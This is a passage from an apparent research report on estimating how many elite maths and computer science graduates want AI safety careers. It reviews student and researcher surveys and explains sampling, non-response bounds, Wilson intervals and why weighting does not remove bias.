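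A sponsor known for safety work can create a similar pressure, because students who get a questionnaire from 80,000 Hours or MATS can guess which answer the organisation would like. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the AI Impacts survey was biased towards alarm. AI Impacts says its invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". In 2022 it also sent invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of two institutes known for work on existential risk, and each combination of logos got a response rate of 8 or 9 per cent. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says this was not a careful experiment. The result is mild evidence that the logos did not affect how many people replied, but it doesn't show whether a sponsor's name changes their answers. A survey of graduates could test that by naming the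 sponsor at the start for a random half of the students and at the end for the other half.

### A sample question set

The questions below are for final-year students. A university careers service could send them out under the title "Your plans after graduation". Students should see one question at a time and be unable to go back, so that later questions can't change earlier answers. Before sending them, the researchers should ask a few students to think aloud while answering, as AI Impacts does, to check whether students understand the questions as intended.

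1. **"What job would you most like to have two years from now?"** (Open answer.) This comes first because nothing has yet reminded the student of AI. It will give a low figure, but the people it finds are likely to be serious.

2. **"Which of these would you seriously consider as your next step? Tick all that apply."** (A list of about twelve options in random order, including a doctorate, finance, software, general AI development, AI safety research and AI policy.) This measures the wider group whom recruiters might persuade. The random order stops any option from benefiting because it is at the top.

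3. **"Which one of these is your first choice?"** (The same list.) Using the same list means that any gap between this answer and the previous one is due to strength of preference and not to different options.

4. **"In a sentence, what do you think people who work in AI safety do?"** (Open answer, with a "don't know" box.) This is a cheap version of Shah's test of understanding. It has to come before the definition, or students will simply copy it.

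5. **"An AI safety job is one whose main purpose is to prevent serious harm from AI systems, through research, engineering or policy. General work at an AI company does not count. How likely are you to apply for an AI safety job in the next twelve months?"** (Very unlikely, fairly unlikely, fairly likely, very likely, don't know.) Everyone now has the same definition and the same deadline. Cowit and Fiesler also used four points and a "don't know" option, because a middle option can mean either a mild opinion or none.

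6. **"What is the main thing that would put you off such a job?"** (Options include the work itself, pay, doubts about being good enough, doubts that the risks are serious, too few vacancies, and nothing.) Two students who both answer "unlikely" may have very different reasons, and a recruiter can do something about some of them.

7. **"In the past twelve months, have you applied for a job, internship or fellowship whose main purpose was AI safety?"** (Yes; no, but I looked for one; no.) This checks stated plans against something the student has done, and the middle option picks up people who wanted to apply but found nothing suitable.

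## What have surveys of students at selective universities found?

No published survey appears to ask top maths or computer science students directly about AI safety careers, though a careers office or campus AI safety group may have polled students without publishing the results. The indirect evidence comes from student journalists, who ask graduating classes which industries they are entering, and from researchers, who ask students how much AI worries them. The closest figures on careers concern AI policy and come from a large public university outside the elite group.

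### Where graduating classes are heading

Student newspapers at Harvard and Princeton survey final-year students every spring. The Harvard Crimson emailed personal links for its latest survey to 1,714 seniors, and 680 (40 per cent) replied between 3 and 15 May (Robinson, Kettles and colleagues, 2026, *The Graduating Class of 2026 by the numbers*). Men and Black students were slightly under-represented and Asian students slightly over-represented, but the respondents were otherwise close in make-up to the class Harvard had admitted.

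In *After Harvard*, Avila Edwards, Hsu and Mete (2026) report that about 62 per cent of respondents were going straight into work. Of those, nearly a fifth were entering finance, 17 per cent consulting and 15 per cent technology. Another 12 per cent of respondents were starting graduate school and 10 per cent a fellowship.

None of the reported categories is AI safety, and graduates entering the field would be spread across several. Someone joining a safety team at Anthropic would presumably count under technology, and someone starting a doctorate on interpretability under graduate school. A place on one of MATS's training programmes might count as a fellowship. Interest in AI safety could therefore double without visibly changing the published figures.

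The numbers are also small. If 62 per cent of 680 respondents were going into work, and 15 per cent of those into technology, the technology group has about 63 people. If three of them were going to do safety work, they would make up about 5 per cent of the technology group but less than 0.5 per cent of all respondents.

The Crimson also asked seniors which field they hoped to be in by their ten-year reunion, which comes closer to measuring aspiration. The most common answer was healthcare, and more than 15 per cent hoped to be in academia. These answers differ from the seniors' first jobs, which suggests that first jobs may be a poor measure of what graduates want. Someone who hopes to end up in AI safety may first spend three years as a software engineer, and a survey of first jobs would record only the engineering.

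About one in five respondents had changed their career plans because of advances in AI. Among those entering technology, roughly 36 per cent had, or about 23 people. But these figures don't distinguish between a student who gave up on software engineering because AI might do the work more cheaply and one who turned down a trading firm to study the dangers of AI. The first kind of change may well be more common, since nearly 57 per cent of the technology group expected AI to harm their careers in the industry.

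More than half of graduates entering finance or consulting said that salary or prestige was the main reason for their plans, compared with 13 per cent of other graduates. In every other sector, the most common reason was passion, social impact or preparation for graduate school. AI safety employers' appeals to do good might therefore work better on students who are not already set on finance or consulting, although students may be reluctant to admit that they chose a job for the money.

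At Princeton, The Daily Princetonian (2026) collected answers from 476 seniors between 23 February and 31 March. The Daily Princetonian (2025) had emailed its previous survey to 1,308 students, and 501 of them (38.3 per cent) replied, a similar share of the class to the Crimson's. According to The Daily Princetonian's *After Princeton* (2026), 17.8 per cent of the 2026 respondents were going on to graduate school or academia, 10.1 per cent into engineering, and 9.2 per cent each into finance and medicine. Software engineering was the fifth most popular choice. These categories are more detailed than Harvard's, but the reported results still have none for AI safety.

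In the Princeton survey, 68.6 per cent of respondents said their plans fitted the university's unofficial motto, "In the Nation's Service and the Service of Humanity". Students going into many different jobs evidently think of their work as serving humanity. This may affect how they answer a question about preventing harm, and telling them that AI safety is socially valuable may do little to set it apart from the job they already have in mind.

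Neither newspaper's career results separate maths and computer science students from the rest. Robinson and colleagues' survey collected each respondent's main subject, so the Crimson could break its results down this way, though the groups would be small.

A university careers office can get a much higher response rate. Harvey Mudd College's *Class of 2026 Senior Outcomes* (2026) covers a small, selective science and engineering college in California. Of 227 graduating students, 222 (98 per cent) responded, and the college counts its maths and computer science majors separately. With so few students missing, non-response is much less of a concern. However, the survey records students' next steps, which depend partly on the offers they received, and the class is too small to measure an uncommon choice precisely.

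### Concern about extinction at Harvard and Penn

Surveys about AI are closer to the subject of AI safety but contain less about careers. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) questioned undergraduates in April 2024, received 326 responses and kept 273. It reports no response rate, so it is unclear how many students saw the survey and ignored it.

Half of the students were concerned that AI would damage their job prospects, and more than half wanted Harvard to offer more classes on the future impacts of AI. About 40 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The wording comes from a one-sentence public statement that many AI researchers and company heads signed in 2023.

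That is a striking level of agreement, but the statement is about what the world should do rather than what students want to do themselves. Most students would presumably agree that pandemics are a global priority too, and very few of them plan to become epidemiologists. Students can also agree without being very pessimistic about AI. One who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might still think that so large a loss deserves attention.

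The Harvard researchers asked about career directions, but the list of careers had no AI safety option. Their data could therefore show whether students who worried about extinction leaned towards technology or government, but not whether any of them wanted to work on the problem.

Students who had taken a class on AI answered the extinction question differently from those who had not (p = 0.005). If the two groups held the same views, a gap at least that large would appear by chance in about one survey in 200. The gap is therefore probably real, but the p-value does not show how large it is. The class may not have caused it, because students with strong views about AI may have been more likely to enrol. The students who had taken an AI class are the closest group in this survey to a technical subgroup, and about half of them expected AI to exceed human abilities at almost all tasks within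 30 years.

A more recent survey at the University of Pennsylvania asked very similar questions of a much less typical group. Causio and Sheoran's *Perceived Adoption, Calibrated Mistrust, and Career Anxiety* reports answers from 119 students at a campus event in February 2026, hosted by the Penn Claude Builder Club, whose members build things with Anthropic's AI model. The online form was open for about three hours, and nobody counted the audience, so the response rate is unknown. Men made up 72 per cent of respondents, although a little over half of the university's students are women. Some 67 per cent of respondents had taken a course in AI or machine learning.

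Half of the Penn students agreed with the statement on extinction risk and 29 per cent disagreed. The share who agreed was higher than Harvard's 40 per cent, but this doesn't show that concern has grown, because the difference may be due entirely to who was surveyed. Students who spend part of a day building with AI probably think about its future more than most undergraduates do. They may also be more enthusiastic about it, which could lower the share who agreed.

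Unlike the Harvard researchers, Causio and Sheoran found no significant difference on any question between students who had taken AI courses and those who had not. This is weak evidence against the Harvard result, because only 39 of the Penn respondents had taken no AI course, and all of those had chosen to come to an AI event.

Among the Penn students, 74 per cent said AI had changed how they thought about their future career, and 60 per cent worried that it would harm their career path. Students who worried more about their careers were also more likely to agree that extinction risk should be a global priority, with a correlation of 0.46 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). One explanation is that some students are generally uneasy about AI and express this in answer to any worrying question about it. If so, a recruiter can learn even less from agreement with the extinction statement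 than it seems, because someone who mainly fears unemployment may want a secure profession more than a job in AI safety.

### Concern at Peking and Tsinghua

In the same month as the Harvard survey, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed students at Peking and Tsinghua, China's two most prestigious universities. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, they reached students through "Treehole", online platforms that only current students of each university can use. Between 18 and 20 April 2024 they collected 1,028 valid responses, 518 from Peking and 510 from Tsinghua. Each respondent received between 3 and 20 yuan (at most about $2.80). The researchers could not calculate a response rate because they could not know how many students had seen the invitation.

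About 60 per cent of the respondents were men. Neither university publishes a breakdown by sex, so the researchers estimated one from departmental announcements and similar sources, and it also came to about 60 per cent men. They therefore did not adjust the results for sex, though the respondents' opinions about AI could still differ from those of other students.

When asked whether AI could threaten the existence of the human race, 17 per cent of the Chinese students agreed, 64 per cent disagreed and 19 per cent were neutral or unsure. The gap between this 17 per cent and Harvard's 40 per cent may not reflect a national difference, because the Harvard students were asked instead whether the world should make the risk a priority. A student who thought the danger remote but worth guarding against could reasonably say no to the first question and yes to the second.

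About 80 per cent of the Chinese students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, but 85 per cent also wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. Only 35 per cent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, while 43 per cent opposed one. A student who is optimistic about AI, favours regulation and opposes a pause might see AI safety as a job for officials, or as a normal part of good engineering. Someone with either attitude could still work in the field, so general optimism about AI is a poor guide to whether a student would do so.

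When students ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the risks of AI, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes, behind surveillance. The results probably differ because the first question compared AI with other causes of extinction, while the second compared extinction with other harms from AI. A student may think nuclear war is more likely than AI to end humanity, but still think extinction would be a worse thing for AI to cause than biased decisions about loans.

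The same thing could happen with a question about careers. A student deciding which global problem to work on would compare AI safety with climate change or pandemics, and on these rankings AI would do badly. A computer science student who has already settled on AI would compare it with building chatbots or self-driving cars, and might rank it quite high. The second comparison is probably more common among maths and computer science graduates, but the Peking–Tsinghua results do not separate students in those subjects from the rest.

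The only hint about technical students comes from comparing the two universities. Half of all respondents thought AI would eventually be more intelligent than humans, and Tsinghua students were less likely to think so than Peking students. The researchers describe Tsinghua as the more scientific of the two and its students as more familiar with AI. Technical knowledge may have made Tsinghua students more sceptical, but the universities differ in many other ways. The published results include nothing on career plans.

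### Interest in AI policy careers

Two surveys did ask computer science students about a career close to AI safety, but neither had an elite sample. Both took place at a large public university in the United States, and the teams recruited students through their courses without testing their ability.

*Computer Science Student Attitudes Towards AI Ethics and Policy*, by Weichert and Eldardiry, reports the first survey, a pilot in an undergraduate machine learning course in April and May 2024. Of the 50 students enrolled, 41 answered at least one question, a high response rate that was no doubt helped by extra credit worth 0.5 per cent of the course grade. Students rated their agreement with the statement "I am interested in AI policy and regulation as a potential career path" on a five-point scale, and 44 per cent agreed or strongly agreed. This is about 17 people, since not everyone answered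 every question.

*Assessing Computer Science Student Attitudes Towards AI Ethics and Policy* (Weichert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the main survey, from autumn 2024. The researchers asked instructors of courses on AI, machine learning and computing ethics to advertise it to their classes. They received 117 responses, about two-thirds from undergraduates and the rest from master's and doctoral students, but gave no response rate. About 37 respondents (32 per cent) agreed with the same career statement.

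Weichert and colleagues suggest that the fall from 44 to 32 per cent is partly due to the inclusion of graduate students, who have begun to specialise. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the 80 undergraduates in the main survey had been as interested as those in the pilot, about 35 of them would have agreed, which means that only two of the 37 graduate students did. Undergraduate interest was probably lower too, perhaps because the main survey drew on a wider range of courses, or by chance, since the pilot was so small.

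The 32 per cent is also a generous measure, since the statement is about a "potential" path and not a first choice. Students had first rated five other statements about regulation, including two on whether the government should do more to protect people from AI. Some who had just agreed that something should be done may have been more inclined to say that they might do it themselves.

Follow-up interviews support a more cautious reading. The team interviewed 13 student volunteers for about 15 minutes each and asked whether they would be interested in a career in AI policy. Two said yes, three were open to considering it and eight said it was not for them. The paper puts the share who are interested or open at 30 to 40 per cent, which is consistent with five out of 13 (38 per cent). But only 15 per cent said yes outright, and people who volunteer for an interview about AI may be keener than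 average.

The students' reasons for saying no are perhaps the most useful result for a recruiter. Several disliked politics or doubted that regulation would achieve much against very rich companies. One interviewee, called Brett in the paper, found AI ethics and policy among the more interesting parts of technology but did not want the frustration of persuading people to agree with him. The paper uses another student's words, "Not for me, probably for someone else," to sum up the general attitude.

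These surveys also show how much more common concern about AI can be than interest in a related career, because they asked the same students about both. In the main survey, more than 75 per cent worried about the ethical impact of future AI, over twice the share interested in an AI policy career. The gap might be wider for AI safety, since the worries these students chose most often were deepfakes, misinformation and privacy.

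The statement leaves out technical research, which might suit someone who, like Brett, hates politics, so the 32 per cent is not an estimate of interest in AI safety careers or an upper limit on it. Elite students could be less interested than this sample because they have better-paid alternatives, or more interested because they have more reason to think they could get into a small, competitive field.

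### What AI doctoral graduates wanted from a job

The best sample of highly trained people is also the oldest. *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) reports the Georgetown survey, which CSET conducted between November 2019 and January 2020. It covered people with doctorates from the 20 American universities that *U.S. News & World Report* ranked highest for AI. The researchers searched for dissertations, mostly from 2014 to 2018, that contained any of 100 keywords, and checked the results by hand. They found email addresses for 2,325 of these graduates, and 254 completed the questionnaire, a response rate of 11 per cent.

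The survey has no question about AI safety. The researchers asked "How likely are you to consider a job in the following sectors?" and respondents rated each sector separately.

| Sector | Likely to consider a job there |
|---|---|
| Academia | 75 per cent |
| Large company | 68 per cent |
| Small company | 44 per cent |
| Non-profit organisation | 34 per cent |
| Government | 31 per cent |

A safety researcher could work in any of these sectors, so the figures don't measure interest in AI safety. They do suggest that in 2019 an independent safety nonprofit would have started at a disadvantage in hiring compared with a university or a large company, even among people who liked the research. Aiken and colleagues found that respondents considered nonprofits most attractive for their social impact and unattractive for their pay. A lack of recruiting may have contributed, since fewer than one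 in five respondents had ever heard from a recruiter about a nonprofit or government job.

The ranking probably overstates the appeal of universities. People tended to prefer the sector they already worked in, and 54 per cent of the respondents worked in academia. CSET's own study of career histories had found that only 34 per cent of such graduates worked in academia, while 60 per cent worked in the private sector. Academics may be more willing to answer surveys, and their email addresses are easier to find.

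Respondents also rated what made a job attractive. Between 64 and 70 per cent rated each of four factors extremely important: room to grow, good colleagues, interesting technical problems and the freedom to pursue their own research. Only about half said the same of social impact. Safety employers might therefore have appealed more to this group by advertising interesting technical problems than by advertising social impact.

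Social impact also seemed to matter less when respondents recalled how they had chosen their first job after the doctorate. Part of the difference may come from the format, since they could pick at most five considerations here but could call everything extremely important in the question about attractive jobs. But people choosing between real job offers also have to give some things up, so the question about first jobs may be the better guide to what they would do. American citizens were more likely than international graduates to have considered social impact, while international graduates working in the United States gave more weight to pay and immigration. A fall in international enrolment could therefore make doctoral graduates as a group look more idealistic even if nobody changed their mind.

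The survey is useful as an early baseline. Most respondents had finished their doctorates by 2018, well before ChatGPT, when far fewer people worked in AI safety. CSET could repeat the sector question with recent graduates of the same universities to find out whether nonprofits and government had become more appealing, but it would have to add a question to learn anything about AI safety.

### The surveys compared

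| Survey | Covers top graduates? | Separates maths and computer science? | Asks about careers? | Asks about AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard seniors, 2026 (Avila Edwards and colleagues) | Yes, by university; all subjects | Not in its career results | Yes, next step and ten-year hopes | No such career category reported |
| Princeton seniors, 2026 (The Daily Princetonian) | Yes, by university; all subjects | Not in its career results | Yes, next step | No such career category reported |
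| Harvard undergraduates, 2024 (*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*) | Students, by university; all subjects | Compares students by whether they had taken an AI class | Yes, direction and worries | Extinction risk, but no safety career option |
| Penn club event, 2026 (Causio and Sheoran) | Students at one AI event | Compares students by AI coursework | Worries and changed thinking | Extinction risk only |
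| Peking and Tsinghua, 2024 (Jamestown Foundation) | Students, by university; all subjects | No | No career result reported | Views on risk and regulation only |
| Georgetown, 2019–20 (Aiken and colleagues) | Yes, doctoral graduates in AI | No | Yes, by sector | No |
| Public university pilot, 2024 (Weichert and Eldardiry) | No | One machine learning course | Yes, AI policy | Ethics and policy, not technical safety |
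| Public university, autumn 2024 (Weichert and colleagues) | No | Computer science courses only | Yes, AI policy | Ethics and policy, not technical safety |

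## How far can sampling and non-response distort the answer?

Even a survey with well-worded questions can give the wrong figure for the share of graduates who want careers in AI safety. Its sampling frame may leave out part of the target population (coverage error). The graduates who respond may differ from those who don't (non-response bias). And there may be too few respondents to measure a preference that only a few per cent of graduates hold. A bigger sample helps only with the last problem.

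### Graduates the frame leaves out

The size of a coverage error depends on how many people the frame misses and how different they are:

coverage error = share missed × (share aspiring among those covered − share aspiring among those missed)

Suppose a careers office has working addresses for 800 of 1,000 top graduates, and 5 per cent of those 800 aspire to an AI safety career. If 15 per cent of the other 200 do, the true share is 7 per cent, and the survey will be two percentage points too low even if all 800 answer. This could happen if the most eager graduates left early to join AI companies and dropped off the list.

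Surveys that recruit through the AI safety community probably err in the opposite direction, and by much more. In early 2021 AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, ran an open survey about the obstacles those people faced. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, the survey's organiser said that most respondents were strangers to the organisation, because the team had spread the survey as widely as it could. The organiser estimated from the times at which responses arrived that about half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. The comment corrected the paper's original description of the respondents as people the organisation had already worked with.

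People who watch videos about AI safety and then fill in a form about AI safety careers are not typical graduates. This mattered little for the survey's purpose, which was to learn what help interested people wanted. Respondents in industry were more interested in jobs and internships, for example, while academics more often wanted reading lists and project ideas. But we could infer almost nothing about graduates in general from the share of respondents who wanted to enter the field. The same analysis covers 61 people who answered a survey connected with AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. The vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next, as might be expected of people who chose to take the course.

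### The dispute over AE Studio's survey

An open survey is harder to judge when the respondents do seem to be the right people. In early 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, say they recruited virtually all the respondents by posting on LessWrong, an online forum where many people in the field write. For each eligible respondent, the company donated $40 to an AI safety organisation that the respondent chose.

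Readers questioned the sample from the start. Under the original invitation, *Survey for alignment researchers*, one asked whether someone who had only taken an introductory course counted as an alignment researcher. AE Studio replied that the form asked about this and that anyone "associated with alignment" should take part. Another reader had given up partway through because the survey was long and had compulsory questions that did not interest them. This reader guessed that the people who finished it valued their time less and were more junior, and that the "leaders" among them ran small, informal organisations, but admitted to speculating from memory.

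A third reader had heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money, and filled it in largely to send the $40 there. This reader doubted they had done enough research to count. The camp received $1,480 of the $3,720 that AE Studio gave on behalf of alignment researchers, more than any other organisation.

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* offers a reasonable defence, replying that about 80 per cent of the sample had funding for their work and about 75 per cent had done it for more than a year. Only 7 of 124 respondents said they were involved with AI Safety Camp, whose public appeal for money might have attracted donations from anyone. The respondents included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and 18 per cent said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

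This is good evidence that most respondents were not hobbyists, but it doesn't show that they were typical of the field. An organisation appears on the authors' list if a single person there answered, and nobody knows how many researchers saw the post and ignored it. The overall level of support for pausing or dramatically slowing AI development also depends on how many beginners answered. Using the public data, the third reader found that about 55 per cent of respondents who had published a paper supported this, compared with 75 per cent of those who had not. The authors replied that both numbers were interesting and that they had released the data so that readers could make such comparisons.

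In AE Studio's parallel survey of about 250 active effective altruists, respondents rated AI risk as less promising than global health or animal welfare. A commenter from Rethink Priorities, which runs a larger survey of the movement, objected that more than 500 respondents to the larger survey worked at effective altruist organisations, and that this group put AI risk and biosecurity first. AE Studio replied that the samples differed and that it had asked how "promising" each cause was, not how much money it should get. It added that it would trust the larger survey more as a guide to priorities. Since both the people and the questions differed, it is hard to tell which produced the disagreement.

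### Graduates who do not answer

A complete list of graduates removes coverage error, but many people on it will not reply. Suppose a university invites all 1,000 of its maths and computer science graduates to take a survey. Of the 200 who answer, 30 (15 per cent) say they want an AI safety career. The true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 3 per cent (30 ÷ 1,000), if none of the 800 who did not answer wants one, to 83 per cent (830 ÷ 1,000), if all of them do.

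Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, give the general rule. If *r* is the response rate and *m* is the share of respondents who say yes, then

lowest possible share = *m* × *r*

highest possible share = *m* × *r* + (1 − *r*)

The gap between the two limits is 1 − *r*, the share of people who did not answer, so a larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow it. If the university had invited 10,000 graduates and received 2,000 replies with 300 yeses, the limits would still be 3 and 83 per cent.

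By this rule, Harvey Mudd's survey of its graduating class, which had a response rate of 98 per cent, leaves a gap of about two percentage points on any question that every respondent answered. The gap is 60 points for the Harvard Crimson's survey of seniors and 89 for CSET's survey of doctoral graduates.

Pollsters usually report only sampling error, which arises because a random sample differs by chance from the population. Dominitz and Manski use an American election poll from the summer of 2024 to show how much error this can leave out. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 took part, a response rate of about 1.4 per cent. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4 per cent preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. If we assume nothing about the people who did not take part, the best estimate becomes 50.1 per cent,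 with a margin of 49.3 points.

Worst-case limits show how much of a published figure depends on assumptions about the people who did not answer. The limits can be very wide, and the upper one here, 83 per cent of maths graduates wanting to work on AI safety, is implausible. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used such limits for missing survey data in 1953 but then gave them up because they were so often very conservative. Dominitz and Manski recommend stating an assumption about non-respondents openly and working out what follows. In the university example, one might assume that the graduates who did not reply are no keener on AI safety than those who did. At most 15 per cent of them would then want to work on it, and the true share would lie between 3 and 15 per cent.

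We can also assume a response rate for aspirants. If 40 per cent of them reply, the 30 who said yes represent 30 ÷ 0.4 = 75 aspirants, so the true share is 7.5 per cent. The other 170 replies then came from the remaining 925 graduates, a response rate of about 18 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Response rate among aspirants (assumed) | Aspirants among the 1,000 | True share | Response rate among everyone else |
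|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 300 | 30 per cent | 24 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 150 | 15 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 75 | 7.5 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 40 | 4 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 30 | 3 per cent | 18 per cent |

Every row would produce the same 200 replies, including 30 yeses, so the replies alone can't show which row is right. The reported 15 per cent is correct only if aspirants and everyone else answer at the same rate. A low response rate does not by itself make a result wrong, but it allows a larger error if the two groups answer at different rates.

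Graduates who want careers in AI safety are probably more likely than others to respond if the invitation mentions AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports an estimated response rate of 10 per cent and warns that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to take part.

AI Impacts looked for signs of the same problem in its 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that only 10.3 per cent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which the team took as evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the figure excludes people who chose the next answer down, "a lot". In one of the paper's comparisons, 1,113 respondents had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal, and 621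 had thought about it little or very little.

The two groups also differed in how worried they were. Among people who had thought more, 71 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 per cent, compared with 34 per cent of those who had thought less. The combined figure is 58 per cent, but it would be 47 per cent if the group sizes were reversed. It is unclear whether thinking about the subject makes people worried or worried people think about it more. Either way, a survey that attracts people interested in AI risk will make the whole profession look more worried than it is.

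### Too few respondents

Suppose now that everyone in a random sample of 117 students answers, and six say that AI safety is their first choice. The main survey of AI policy careers by Weichert and colleagues had the same number of students. The estimate is 5.1 per cent, but a different random sample of that size might easily have contained three such students or ten.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true share in about 95 of every 100 random samples. For rare answers the Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, works well. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of respondents and *z* is 1.96,

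centre = (*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

With *p* = 6 ÷ 117 and *n* = 117, the centre is 6.6 per cent and the half-width is 4.2 points, so the interval runs from about 2.4 to 10.7 per cent. In a class of 1,000, the survey result is consistent with anywhere from 24 to 107 people putting AI safety first.

The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), gives 1.1 to 9.1 per cent here. It fails if nobody says yes, because it then gives an interval from zero to zero, as if it were certain that no such student exists. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 117 is much more sensible, running from zero to 3.2 per cent.

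Adding respondents reduces this problem, but slowly. If 5 out of 250 students say yes, the estimate is 2 per cent and the interval is 0.9 to 4.6. If 40 out of 2,000 say yes, the estimate is the same and the interval narrows to 1.5 to 2.7. Detecting a change between two years takes even larger samples. Many elite groups have fewer than 2,000 members, but sampling error is smaller when the sample covers much of the group. If the 117 students came from a group of only 500, the interval would be about an eighth narrower.

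Dividing a small sample into groups makes the estimates even less precise. Only 27 academics answered AI Safety Support's question about what information they lacked, so each counted for nearly four percentage points.

All these intervals assume random samples in which everyone answers. In the earlier example, 30 yeses out of 200 replies give a Wilson interval of about 11 to 21 per cent. If 40 per cent of aspirants replied, the true share would be 7.5 per cent, well outside that interval.

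### What better fieldwork can do

The best frame is usually the university registrar's list of everyone who is graduating. It includes students who never open a careers newsletter, and the researcher can send each person a single-use link, which prevents forwarding. *Expert Survey* (2025) suggests that forwarding may have distorted its results. Invitations had gone to roughly equal numbers of experts in different areas of AI safety and security, but the 53 who answered were spread unevenly across those areas. Even with a complete list, some graduates won't reply.

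Students' views on AI are less likely to affect whether they respond to a survey if the invitation is neutral. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed AI researchers in 2016 using invitations that did not mention the survey's content or goals. It is difficult to keep the topic of a well-known survey hidden. By 2023 AI Impacts' emails included links to its previous surveys and some of the researchers' names, so recipients could easily find out the topic. A university survey of graduates' plans would have less trouble keeping its invitation neutral, because most of its questions would be about other careers.

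Payment attracts people who have no interest in the subject. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that, before its main 2023 survey, AI Impacts offered $50 to one trial group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50. It also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders, yet the final response rate was only 15 per cent.

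The form of payment also affects who responds. A $50 reward appeals to almost anyone, but AE Studio's $40 donation to an AI safety organisation was worth most to people who already cared about AI safety. The donation was a sensible way to thank people in the field, but it would probably increase the bias in a survey of graduates.

Reminders raise the response rate and let researchers compare early respondents with late ones. Suppose that 20 of the first 100 respondents to the university survey say yes, but only 10 of the next 100 do. If the 800 who never reply resemble the late group, 80 of them aspire to AI safety careers, and the estimate falls from 15 to 11 per cent. The true figure may be lower still if interest is even weaker among people who never reply. But late respondents may be a poor guide to those people, because they did eventually answer and may have been late only because of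 exams.

A more expensive check is to choose some of the graduates who did not reply at random and try hard to reach them, by telephone if necessary. Suppose the university picks 80 of the 800 and persuades 60 to answer, of whom 3 say yes. Depending on the other 20, between 3 and 23 of the 80 want a career in AI safety. If the 80 are typical of the 800, between 30 and 230 of the 800 do, so the true share for the whole class is between 6 and 26 per cent. That range is still wide, and chance in picking the 80 makes it wider, but it is much narrower than 3 to 83 per cent. For a fixed budget, pursuing these 80 would be more useful than inviting another thousand graduates.

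### Why weighting does not remove the bias

Researchers can also compare respondents with non-respondents on traits they can look up. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compared 406 respondents with 399 non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey with a 20 per cent response rate, in which 91 per cent of respondents and 89 per cent of non-respondents were men. The differences were larger in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, where women were only 66 per cent as likely to respond as the average researcher.

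Researchers can give more weight to answers from an under-represented group. This works well when the groups differ in what they want and the people who reply are typical of their group. For example, if mathematicians are keener on AI safety than computer scientists but reply less often, weighting by degree subject will bring the estimate closer to the truth.

It does not help if aspirants within each group reply more often than others. Suppose that the 1,000 graduates consist of 600 men and 400 women, and that 7.5 per cent of each aspire, which is 45 men and 30 women. Aspirants again answer at a rate of 40 per cent and everyone else at about 18 per cent. The survey then receives replies from 120 men, of whom 18 say yes, and 80 women, of whom 12 say yes. The respondents are 60 per cent men, exactly like the class, so the weights change nothing. The estimate for each sex is 15 per cent, and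 so is the weighted total:

0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 15 = 15 per cent

This is twice the true share, even though the sample looks representative. Weighting by degree does not remove the bias if, within each subject, keen graduates are more likely to respond than others.

To correct the bias directly, researchers would need to weight responses by interest in AI safety. That requires knowing how common this interest is among all graduates, which is roughly what the survey is meant to measure.

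Weighting by background traits therefore assumes that respondents and non-respondents with the same traits want the same things. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) calls a similar assumption, that non-response is random, implausible for voluntary surveys, but notes that survey designers usually apply it through weights. Dominitz and Manski show that if researchers know nothing about the people who did not reply, information about respondents' backgrounds does not narrow the worst-case limits. It helps only if there is some reason to think that non-respondents of a particular kind fall within a narrower range.

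A registrar may have data more relevant to AI safety than gender, such as whether each graduate took a course in AI. Weighting by course-taking would correct the estimate if students who took such courses were keener on AI safety and more willing to reply. It would not help if, among the students who took a course, those who wanted to work on safety were the ones who replied.

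## Do stated aspirations match what graduates go on to do?

Applying to a research programme takes far more effort than answering a survey question and often ends in rejection, so the applications graduates make and the jobs they take are a useful check on what they say they want. But application counts give no information about the people who did not apply, and the number of graduates who end up in AI safety depends on how many jobs there are as well as on how many people want them.

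### Contest winners at MIT

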